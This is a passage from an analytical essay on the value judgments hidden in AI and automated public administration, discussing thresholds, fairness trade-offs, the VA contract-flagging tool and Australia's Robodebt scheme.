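Whom the agency asks about A also matters. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that people who don't receive benefits overestimate how far recipients trust AI in welfare decisions, even when researchers reward them for judging accurately. Non-recipients make up most of the electorate, and they may also misjudge how bad a check feels.

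The formula treats every false accusation as equally bad, although a phone call does far less harm than a month without income. An agency should therefore set a lower threshold for phoning people than for stopping their payments. Limited staff can also determine the threshold unintentionally. If the agency in the table has enough staff for only 800 checks, it will end up with the middle policy regardless of how bad anyone thinks each kind of error is.

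A threshold also loses its intended meaning if the scores aren't calibrated. Smart Check flagged applications that scored above 0.56. If that score were a true probability, the threshold would imply that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But more than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of the city's beneficiaries. If half of the training cases and 7 percent of real applications deserve investigation, and nothing else differs, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real probability of about 9 percent. The threshold would then make sense only if missing a case were ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which reverses the value judgment even though nobody decided to change it. Lighthouse Reports concludes from the large number of wrongly flagged people that the threshold in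 the city's live trial was too low.

### Weights on competing aims

A weighted sum is the simplest way to combine two aims. Suppose an employment office wants to get people into work and cares especially about those who have been unemployed for a long time. It scores each policy as

score = jobs found + k × jobs found by the long-term unemployed,

where k is the weight on the second aim. In an invented example, short courses for everyone lead to 900 jobs, 100 of them for the long-term unemployed. Intensive coaching leads to only 700 jobs, but 250 of them go to the long-term unemployed. If k is 1, the courses score 1,000 and the coaching 950, so the office chooses the courses. If k is 2, the scores are 1,100 and 1,200, so it chooses the coaching.

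Designers who don't want to choose a weight often give every aim the same one. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) lists equal weighting among the common ways to build an index of welfare. The result depends on the units, so equal weighting isn't neutral. Suppose the office serves 5,000 people, of whom 1,000 are long-term unemployed, and measures both aims as percentages. The courses find work for 18 percent of all clients and 10 percent of the long-term unemployed, while the coaching finds work for 14 and 25 percent. The coaching wins by 39 to 28 when the percentages are weighted equally, but the courses win by 1,000 to 950 when the numbers of jobs are.

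### The formula behind the AI Economist's taxes

Multiplying two aims together might seem to avoid the need for a weight. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *The AI Economist*, did this in a simulated economy where software agents gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses to earn coins. At the start of each tax year, an AI planner sets the rates for seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. The agents learn to earn coins without working too hard, while the planner learns which taxes do most for its objective:

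objective = equality × productivity

Productivity is the sum of all incomes. Equality is 1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini, where N is the number of agents and the Gini index is a standard measure of inequality. Equality is 1 if everyone has the same income and 0 if one agent has all the income.

Multiplied out, this formula is a weighted sum of incomes, with implicit weights that depend only on income rank. With four agents, each coin counts 2 for the poorest, 4/3 for the next, 2/3 for the third and 0 for the richest. If their incomes are 10, 30, 60 and 200 coins, the objective is 20 + 40 + 40 + 0 = 100. If the richest agent earns another 50 coins and keeps them all, productivity rises from 300 to 350, but the objective stays at 100 because equality falls by just enough to cancel the gain.

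People could reasonably disagree with each of these weights. Some would say that extra income is worth something whoever gets it, and others that the poorest should count for much more than double. The formula also ignores how hard the agents work. Zheng and colleagues tried a second objective that counts effort. It adds up the agents' utilities, weighting each by the inverse of the agent's income, so an agent with 10 coins counts twenty times as much as one with 200.

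The choice of objective affected how the taxes ranked. On the second objective, a tax based on the economist Emmanuel Saez's formula always beat a version of the US federal income tax. On equality times productivity, the federal tax often did better than the Saez tax, especially with ten agents. The AI planner did best overall because it could learn new taxes for each objective. In a four-agent economy, it beat the Saez tax by 12 percent on equality times productivity and by 8 percent on the second objective. Its tax schedules for the two objectives were similar with four agents but clearly different with ten.

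The planner did not remove the conflict between the two aims, since having no taxes always gave the highest productivity and the lowest equality. Zheng and colleagues say that their results aren't ready for use in real policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that the ranking of taxes depends on the chosen objective and on the assumption that agents can respond only in ways the simulation includes. Real taxpayers might move abroad, for example.

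### Fairness measures that conflict

A legislature might also require the system to treat different groups fairly. It would then have to say what fairness means, because several common measures of fairness can't all be satisfied at once.

The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organization ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova showed that both sides could be correct, by means of an identity that holds for any yes-or-no classification:

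FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In benefit checks, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of honest claimants whom the system flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of wrong claims that the system misses. The base rate, p, is the share of a group's claims that are wrong. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and FNR, they must have different FPRs.

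Suppose two districts have 1,000 claimants each, with 400 wrong claims in the first and 200 in the second. In both districts the system catches 60 percent of the wrong claims, and 75 percent of its flags are right. In the first district it flags 320 people, 80 of them honest, which is 13 percent of the 600 honest claimants. In the second it flags 160 people, 40 of them honest, which is 5 percent of the 800 honest claimants. An honest person in the first district is more than twice as likely to be flagged. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so a similar gap was unavoidable.

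Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, equal average scores in both groups among people who have the predicted trait, and equal average scores in both groups among people who don't. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect. The result applies to human judges as well as algorithms, so going back to caseworkers would not avoid the trade-off.

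An agency can equalize error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then two people with the same score can get different treatment. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through a case with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 flags more honest people in that group, which raises its false positive rate to 26.9 percent, the same as the first group's. By Chouldechova's identity, only about 54 percent of the flags in the second group would be right, compared with 73 percent in the first.

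Later research suggests that these conflicts are often milder in practice. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and Drushchak, 2023) shows that many models can satisfy several measures at once if people accept small differences between groups. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) reports a similar result from tests on 18 real datasets, and *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) reports that near-agreement between the measures tends to become easier as models become more accurate. According to *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), some of the measures can hold exactly at the same time if people change their behavior in response to the rule.

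Better AI should therefore reduce the problem, but somebody still has to decide how large a difference is acceptable. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that differences can be very small on all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or predictions are nearly perfect. A legislature also can't solve the problem by listing every measure it can think of. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when the data for two groups differ, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness measures and still violate another one.

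Amsterdam had to make this choice. Its first model flagged 44 percent of the non-Dutch applicants who did not need investigating, compared with 26 percent of the Dutch ones. But among the applicants it flagged, 40 percent of the Dutch were flagged wrongly, compared with 33 percent of the non-Dutch. The city decided to equalize the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

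To achieve this, the city gave some training cases more influence than others. In tests, most of the difference between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared, although full-time parents fared worse than before relative to other applicants. In a live trial in 2023, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants wrongly flagged more often than others. The model also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. Using it led to more investigations, but these did not find problem applications at a noticeably higher rate than caseworkers had, and the city abandoned it. The city had made its value judgment openly and carefully, but the model's results in the trial did not reflect that judgment.

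### Recovering the weights in an existing program

The threshold formula can also be used in reverse, to work out the value judgment that an existing threshold implies. If an agency checks people who score 0.3 but not those who score 0.1, it is acting as if missing an overpayment were between 2.3 and 9 times as bad as a false accusation, whether or not anyone decided that. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight developed a similar method for whole programs and applied it to PROGRESA, a program the Mexican government launched in 1997 that ranked households by a poverty score and gave cash to poor ones.

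A household's high rank could mean that the program valued that household more, or simply that the household would benefit more from the money. To separate these explanations, the researchers first estimated how much different kinds of households gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They could do this because the government had chosen at random which villages would join the program first. They then modeled the value of helping each household as

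value = weight on the household × (weighted sum of its gains + a fixed value of receiving the cash),

and looked for the weights that best explained the actual ranking.

Björkegren and colleagues found that the program had implicitly given indigenous households about 17 percent less weight than other households, after accounting for how much more they gained from the cash. This was surprising because the poverty score seemed to favor them, ranking them about 60 percent higher than otherwise similar households, according to VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026). The program had given extra weight to households that were poorer, larger or less educated, and it had placed a higher value on consumption than the households themselves did.

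The researchers also compared the program's weights with public opinion. In a 2023 survey of 429 residents of Mexico, the typical respondent gave indigenous households slightly more weight than others and gave children's health more weight than the program had. The researchers calculated that a program aimed only at schooling would have given priority to richer households, while one aimed only at consumption would have favored indigenous households even more strongly than PROGRESA did.

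This kind of audit also involves value judgments. The main estimate measures consumption on a logarithmic scale, so a 10 percent gain counts the same for a rich household as for a poor one. If each peso counts the same, the implied weight on indigenous households becomes positive but remains much smaller than their ranking suggests. The researchers also had to decide which characteristics could have affected a household's weight, and the method ignores any benefit they didn't measure. So the finding that PROGRESA undervalued indigenous households is uncertain, but the evidence that their high ranking mostly reflected larger benefits is stronger.

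The method also works when an auditor can see only who received help and who didn't. Auditors could therefore try it on a language-model agent, which has no written weights. They would need good estimates of how much each kind of person gains from a decision. These are easiest to get from a randomized trial, which an agency could run before deploying the agent.

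## Whether those value judgments make AI administration policy-making

Critics of the division of labor can argue that designers who make these value judgments are making policy, which the proposal reserves for citizens. The argument has four premises:

1. Every AI system needs choices that the stated aim does not settle.
2. Some of those choices rest on values as well as evidence.
3. Each of them affects many people in the same way.
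4. Making choices of that kind is making policy.

*Policy-making* here means adopting a general standard that decisions follow in practice, on a matter where people who agree about the facts and the law's aim still have serious reason to disagree. A minister who orders every benefits office to accept forms up to two weeks late after a hospital stay makes policy, because staff follow the order in every such case and people who agree about the facts and the aim can still object to it. A caseworker who excuses one late form sets no general standard, and an engineer who calculates the load on a bridge settles nothing that informed people dispute. A much broader or narrower definition would settle the argument in advance. If policy is anything a government does that affects people, a clerk who words a letter makes policy, and if it is only what legislatures enact, no agency ever does.

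Under this definition, AI administration might not be policy-making if the legislature has already set the standard, staff routinely overrule the system, or the choice is too trivial for anyone to care about. Even if it is policy-making, that would not make it illegitimate, since agencies lawfully make policy with powers that legislatures have given them. But somebody would have to authorize the values involved. The original proposal avoids this requirement by treating the choice of means as a factual question.

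The first premise is slightly too strong. When a statute gives exact tax rates, the designers of software that calculates the tax have little to decide beyond rounding. But most public aims are closer to "reduce wrong payments without burdening honest claimants", which leaves designers to decide everything from the proxy to the threshold.

### Rudner and Jeffrey on accepting a hypothesis

The threshold formula already supports the premise about values, because it requires a comparison between two kinds of mistake. The philosopher Richard Rudner made a more general argument in 1953, which Jeffrey (1956) quotes and then answers in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough. That depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically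 ethical sense". Suppose tests make it equally probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus and that a batch of roller-skate bearings is free of faulty ones. A manufacturer could reasonably sell the bearings and destroy the vaccine.

Benefits agencies face the same problem when they match records. Suppose software finds 100,000 pairs of records, each 98 percent likely to belong to the same person. If the agency accepts all of them, it will wrongly link two people's records about 2,000 times. That may be tolerable if a match only leads to a letter, but not if it stops someone's payments. In Herbert Simon's terms, "these records belong to the same person" is a factual premise. If Rudner is right, the agency can't accept it without an ethical premise about how sure it needs to be.

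Jeffrey replied that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis is rather than accept or reject it. The vaccine might be for children or for pet monkeys, and a scientist who declares it safe or unsafe can't suit both the physician and the veterinarian. If the scientist reports, say, a 99 percent probability that it contains no live virus, the veterinarian can use it and the physician can refuse it, each applying their own values to the same evidence.

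This division of labor works well for predictive scores. If a model produces calibrated probabilities and a minister sets the threshold, the model's designers don't have to decide how bad a needless check is.

It works less well for the judgments that go into a probability. Rudner had anticipated the reply and objected that a scientist who reports a probability of p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept such hypotheses either, but he considered the objection one of the strongest against his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it. The objection applies to Amsterdam's welfare model, because every score was computed as if the subjective labels in its training data were correct.

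Advisers also have to put their results in a form other people can use. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that this is one reason science advisers can't avoid value judgments. For example, a designer might show caseworkers green, amber and red labels instead of probabilities. Wherever the designer puts the boundary between amber and red, caseworkers will treat people on either side of it differently.

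Even when an AI system reports only a probability, it leaves the decision to others only if they are able to make it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, describe a personnel officer whose managers strongly encourage the use of software that rates job applicants. The officer has too little training to know when the software is unsuitable and too little time to assess applicants independently, so the rating largely determines the decision that the officer formally makes.

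Jeffrey's reply is least useful for language-model agents. An agent handling a claim has to accept many hypotheses, such as that a payslip is genuine or that a letter describes a hospital stay, because each step builds on the one before. It could report its uncertainty about every step, but an official who reviewed all those reports would be redoing much of the agent's work.

### How discretion moves from caseworkers to designers

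Caseworkers have always made value judgments, but each caseworker's judgments affect only their own clients. Bovens and Zouridis (2002), in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies*, described how computers were changing this in large public agencies. Officials who dealt with individual clients used to have ample discretion, but in some fields they had vanished, and system analysts and software designers had become the key actors. In what Bovens and Zouridis called a system-level bureaucracy, a designer who allows seven extra days to submit a form after a hospital stay has decided against every former patient whose form is nine days late.

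In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron described how programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that no law contained. Claimants were subject to these rules as if the legislature had passed them, and Citron argued that programmers could in effect change policy this way without the public notice and comment that new rules normally require. The case is strong evidence that one line of code can affect many people, but weaker evidence that programmers make value judgments, since these rules were apparently mistakes in translating the law.

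Vredenburgh (2023) argues in *AI and bureaucratic discretion* that AI systems in public administration are often better compared to officials who deal directly with the public than to policymakers or neutral tools. Vredenburgh thinks these systems often act like indifferent bureaucrats. Zacka (2017), in *When the State Meets the Street*, treats indifference as one of three pathologies of frontline officials, along with those of the "enforcer" and the "caregiver".

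Vredenburgh's warning that AI can make an agency's moral dispositions too uniform gives some reason to call AI administration policy-making, despite the comparison with caseworkers. In an office of 50 caseworkers, a claimant who gets an indifferent one may get a more sympathetic one next time. If one system handles every case, any indifference in how it treats claimants is in effect the policy of the whole office.

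Moving discretion to designers also has an advantage, because citizens can read, debate and change one central rule more easily than the habits of 50 caseworkers. It does not have to obscure who is responsible, either. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that when responsibility becomes unclear, the cause is how people designed the institution, and that AI does not make this inevitable.

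An agency can also choose not to standardize a decision. Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration*, regards the choice of which decisions to standardize as a constitutional question and wants AI to support officials without displacing them. That would preserve some variation in how caseworkers decide, and the unequal treatment that results.

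### Four replies from defenders of the division of labor

Defenders can reply that the legislature could set the weights itself. If it declared how many times worse a missed overpayment is than a needless check, the threshold would follow, and a system that used it would be carrying out policy made by elected politicians. Legislating that ratio would also be safer than legislating the threshold, which can lose its intended meaning if the scores aren't calibrated, as in Amsterdam. Engineers would have to correct the scores before applying the ratio.

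This is the best of the replies, but it covers only the choices that legislators know about. They could quickly decide how much worse one mistake is than another, but they are unlikely to debate how to label old cases or which groups to compare in a fairness test. Designers will also keep finding new questions as they build the system. Constitutional law may require the legislature to answer some of these questions itself, but legislators can't answer all of them in advance.

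Another reply is that the system can show people the options and let them choose. A minister who saw how many honest claimants each threshold would affect could make an informed decision without understanding the model. But whoever prepares the list of options influences the decision, because ten yes-or-no design choices can combine in 1,024 ways and no minister will compare them all. If the list contains only three thresholds for stopping payments, the minister may never learn that phoning claimants first would prevent most of the mistakes. The agency could reduce this power by letting opposition parties and claimants' groups run the model with their own settings.

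A designer might also infer the missing value from existing law. Suppose a statute lets the agency reclaim money only if a claimant was more likely than not overpaid. That implies a threshold of 0.5 and treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. But the statute is about reclaiming money, and the agency might reasonably require less certainty to ask a claimant a question, or more to stop a family's only income. Choosing which legal rule to borrow from is partly a value judgment. Courts make such judgments too, but they publish their reasons, and the losing side can often appeal.

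Inferring values from past practice is riskier. Mexico's PROGRESA program apparently gave indigenous households a low weight, which the government may never have noticed. A system that learned its values from the program's record could have copied that weight.

Finally, defenders can say that some choices are too small to matter. The definition of policy-making allows for this, since nobody has serious reason to care whether a weight is $111 or $112 if the same people get the same treatment. An agency can check by running the system with each option. If allowing eight extra days instead of seven changes 12 decisions out of 10,000, and none of the 12 people loses an income, a designer can safely choose either number.

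The agency also has to check whether the people affected all belong to one group and what effect the small choices have together. Thirty settings that each send another 1 percent of honest claimants for review could together burden almost a third of those claimants.

Together, these replies show that designing an AI system doesn't always involve making policy. They hold where elected politicians have settled the value, or where the choice makes little difference. Designers make policy when they settle a serious disagreement for many people and nobody with the authority to settle it has considered it. The argument therefore shows that choosing means isn't always a purely factual question, but it doesn't show that AI can't administer values that citizens have chosen.

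### Instructions that leave the weights to a language model

Legislators can correct a weight more easily if it is written down. In 2025, ProPublica obtained the code of an AI tool that sorted contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans. President Trump had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and the VA had about 76,000. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care, wrote the first version in two days for the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body that Elon Musk then ran. The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts as "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation.

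Lavingia instructed an OpenAI language model, in ordinary English, to flag anything that wasn't "directly supporting patient care". ProPublica analyzed the instructions separately and found that they defined important terms vaguely or not at all. The model flagged several contracts for internet service, describing one as "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care". It also flagged a contract to maintain the ceiling lifts that staff use to move patients. The instructions, as they appear in Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, also told the model to spare health-care computer infrastructure that directly supported patient care. The model therefore had to decide how direct the support had to be.

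The instructions did not specify how much worse it was to cancel a necessary contract than to keep a useless one. ProPublica found that the only clarifications responding to past errors addressed cases where the model had flagged too few contracts. Lavingia guessed that a colleague had complained that an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". Such revisions have much the same effect as lowering a threshold for flagging contracts, but nobody has to state or defend a number.

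Many of the tool's failures were technical. The model was outdated even then and received only about the first 2,500 words of each contract. It valued around 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. A current model given the whole ceiling-lift contract would identify the lifts as critical safety devices. But it could not determine from any contract how far removed from bedside care a service should be before the VA cuts it.

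Whether the tool made policy depends on how people used its list. Lavingia said that nobody cancelled a contract without human review, and the VA said that its contracting experts and senior staff reviewed these decisions. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, but this doesn't show that the tool caused the cancellations. VA employees said they couldn't see who made the final decisions. Lavingia's phrase and the model's reading of it worked as policy if reviewers usually followed the list, but not if they examined each contract afresh and used the list only as a suggestion of where to look.

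Lavingia also published a version of the code, so anyone could read the instructions. That is more open than many agencies are, but readers can't tell from the instructions how a model will decide borderline cases. To find out, an agency could run the model on varied sample cases and ask elected officials which results they reject. It would have to repeat this with each new model, because another model might apply the same instructions differently.

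### The developer's values in a general-purpose model

When an agency's instructions are vague, a model's behavior depends partly on how its developer trained it. OpenAI describes the behavior it wants in a public document called the Model Spec. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in matters of ethics. It adds that a model whose only rule was to be helpful and safe would have to decide for itself which content to refuse. This supports the critics' premise about values, even though OpenAI has good reason to promote what intelligence can do.

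OpenAI revised the document in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. An agency that built its own benefits system on the model would be a developer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

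Defenders of the division of labor can find support in the Spec too. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the Spec's warning about models that privately decide what someone "really" wants or what a future society should choose. A model may point out consequences that people have overlooked, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as a decision they have already made. A model that followed this guidance in a benefits agency would notice that its instructions didn't balance savings against needless checks, and would ask how to weigh them. One answer could cover thousands of claims. But OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

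If the agency never answers, OpenAI's defaults help determine what the agent does. The company's guidance on side effects favors reversible and proportionate actions, which might lead an agent to write to claimants before stopping their payments. Many citizens would welcome that, but no legislature chose it, and the same default would apply in every agency that used the model without changing it. OpenAI takes public feedback, but a group of its staff approves the final text. Publishing the defaults at least lets an agency find the ones it dislikes, and Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override the guidance on side effects.

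A developer's values might also be better than the government's. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a company that supplies a public administration with software for making important decisions about people. Its chief executive has the software follow sounder principles than the administration asked for, and the community benefits, but the administration doesn't understand the software well enough to know this. They argue that democratic self-government requires accountability for its own sake, and an administration can't give citizens the real reasons for its decisions if it doesn't know them. If the administration learned of the company's principles and preferred them, it could adopt them openly, and voters who disagreed would know whom to vote against.

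## Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Voters can punish a government for harsh administration only once they know about it, and in Australia and the Netherlands they didn't know for years. Both countries set out to recover benefits from people who weren't entitled to them, much like the benefits agency in the earlier example. Both used fairly simple automation and demanded large sums from people who owed little or nothing. In Australia, the scheme contradicted a law that parliament had passed. In the Netherlands, the highest administrative court approved the harshest part of the policy for years before it reversed its position.

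### Income averaging in Australia

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery scheme that Australia's Department of Human Services ran from 2015 to 2019. Its aim was lawful, since the government may recover overpaid income support. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The means was a calculation called income averaging. A recipient's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only the total an employer reported for a period of employment, often a whole year. The department's software divided this total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was more than a recipient could earn without losing some benefit, the department concluded that it had overpaid them.

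Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits, correctly reporting no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight before losing any benefit (the free area) and lose 60 cents for each dollar above that (the taper). The software then calculates that the person was overpaid by (1,000 − 150) × 0.6 = A$510 in each fortnight on benefits. Over 13 fortnights, this comes to a debt of A$6,630, although the person owes nothing. The department also added a 10 percent penalty to debts, which here would be another A$663.

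Averaging can also miss real overpayments. Under the same rules, someone who spent the whole year on benefits and hid A$1,950 of earnings in each of two fortnights would have an average income of A$150 a fortnight. That equals the free area, so the software would find no debt.

Income averaging is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who studies social policy, points out in Austaxpolicy that it works particularly badly for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts* records that Whiteford warned about averaging in 2017, but thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that".

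Averaging was more than a technical mistake, because it in effect replaced the benefit Parliament had created with a different one. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains that the law looks at each fortnight separately because Parliament wanted to support people in the periods when they needed help. Someone who earned nothing in a given fortnight would receive money then. Parliament could have created a benefit based on average income, for people whose income is low over a longer period, but it hadn't.

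### Making recipients disprove their debts

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt. Staff selected about 20,000 files a year in which the discrepancy was large and overpayment was very likely. A compliance officer would read the file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, require the employer to provide details. Officers averaged income only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that the average was accurate.

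The department designed Robodebt to cover 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years with as little staff work as possible. It sent recipients their employer's figure for their income and left them to explain any discrepancy online. If they didn't reply or couldn't explain it, the software averaged the figure and raised a debt. It did the same if they confirmed the figure. Many did so because it was their correct income for the year, and nobody had warned them that the software would then average it.

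Disproving a debt was often difficult. The demands went back as far as five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and some letters went to old addresses. The department left its compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. In trials in 2015, only about 40 percent of recipients had made contact. The department treated silence as proof of a debt, which had much the same effect as setting a very low threshold. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

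The automation was crude, and a clerk with a calculator could have done the averaging. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a lawyer who notes that Robodebt was not technically an AI system. But the department had once reviewed 20,000 files a year, and the software let it send that many notices a week. The software also removed the officer who might have noticed that a student had worked only over the summer.

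### Legal advice that officials ignored

The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, saw the legal problem before the scheme began. In late 2014, its lawyers advised that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. A memo to ministers in February 2015 repeated the department's view that the proposal would need new legislation. By early March, the version for Cabinet falsely stated that how officials assessed income would not change. It didn't mention averaging and claimed that no legislation was necessary.

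Because of this omission, citizens' representatives in parliament never had the chance to accept or reject a change in the law. The Royal Commission observed that new legislation would have had to retrospectively change the basis on which people had received benefits years earlier, and that it would certainly have met opposition in parliament and from the public.

Scott Morrison, who later became prime minister, was the minister for social services at the time. The Royal Commission described his approach to officials in words that could come from a defense of the division of labor: "having set the policy direction, expect them to get on and deliver it". He had publicly promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". The Royal Commission concluded that he allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the advice about legislation had been reversed. Justice Beach quotes these findings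 at length in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026).

By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about people with plainly wrong debts, including a report of a young man's suicide. The Royal Commission thought the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then. Instead, a lawyer in the Department of Social Services wrote new advice that officials could use averaging "as a last resort", citing no statute or case. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, was examining the scheme and received the new advice and, on request, the advice from 2014. Officials explained the contradiction between the two by falsely claiming that they had changed the scheme in the meantime. The Ombudsman's report in April 2017 didn't question whether averaging was legal, and ministers then cited it as proof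 that the scheme was lawful.

Other warnings also failed to stop the averaging. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed benefit decisions, repeatedly set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department complied in each case but kept averaging in all the others, which it could do more easily because the tribunal didn't publish these rulings. In August 2018, an outside law firm drafted advice that averaging was not permissible, but the departments never had the advice finalized or acted on it.

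Friedrich believed that fellow experts can tell when officials ignore professional knowledge, and he was right about Robodebt. Government lawyers identified the fault before the scheme started, but their advice had little effect because the officials who received it could conceal or ignore it.

Two recipients challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019. In the first case, *Masterton*, the department avoided a ruling by recalculating the debt as zero. In September, the Solicitor-General, a senior government lawyer, advised that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the same period. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, in November. As part of the settlement, the court declared that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. Shortly before the settlement became formal,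 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged data alone.

According to Justice Beach, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The Royal Commission gave slightly lower totals and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also found that fraud in the welfare system was minuscule, contrary to what ministers had told the public over the years.

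### Settlements, corruption findings and law reform

In 2020, the government promised to refund or cancel debts based on averaging, and in November it settled a class action. HRLC's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* explains that the settlement's A$112 million covered interest and legal costs. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021. He called the scheme a "shameful chapter" in the history of Australian social security, but wasn't convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful. The New Daily's *'Shameful chapter'* (2021) quotes him as saying that one should usually prefer a "stuff-up" to a conspiracy as an explanation.

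The Royal Commission then made thousands of documents public, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. Two members of the class action sought to appeal the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent. This led to a new settlement, which Justice Beach approved on June 23, 2026. The government will pay up to A$548.5 million more, including A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion, which is more than the whole package was supposed to save.

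People who repaid an unlawful debt can take a fixed A$1,750 without proving any harm, or ask for an individual assessment that could pay much more. People close to someone whose death a robodebt helped to cause can claim if the death led them to develop a psychiatric illness. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, and individual payments should begin in mid-2028. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reports that the government also plans a law to stop the compensation from reducing anyone's benefits.

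In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) published its findings on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* finds that two of them, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Withnell intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either to prosecutors, partly because key admissions they made during its investigation are inadmissible in criminal proceedings. It cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison. According to SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt*, it attributed Morrison's failure to notice the misleading advice to shortcomings in the departments. The Royal Commission had been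 more critical and concluded that Morrison failed in a minister's duty, which is compatible with the finding that he wasn't corrupt.

Law reform has been slower. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, with a clear route to review and business rules that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to audit automated systems for fairness and bias. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, at least in principle. But Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the government was still only promising to develop a framework.

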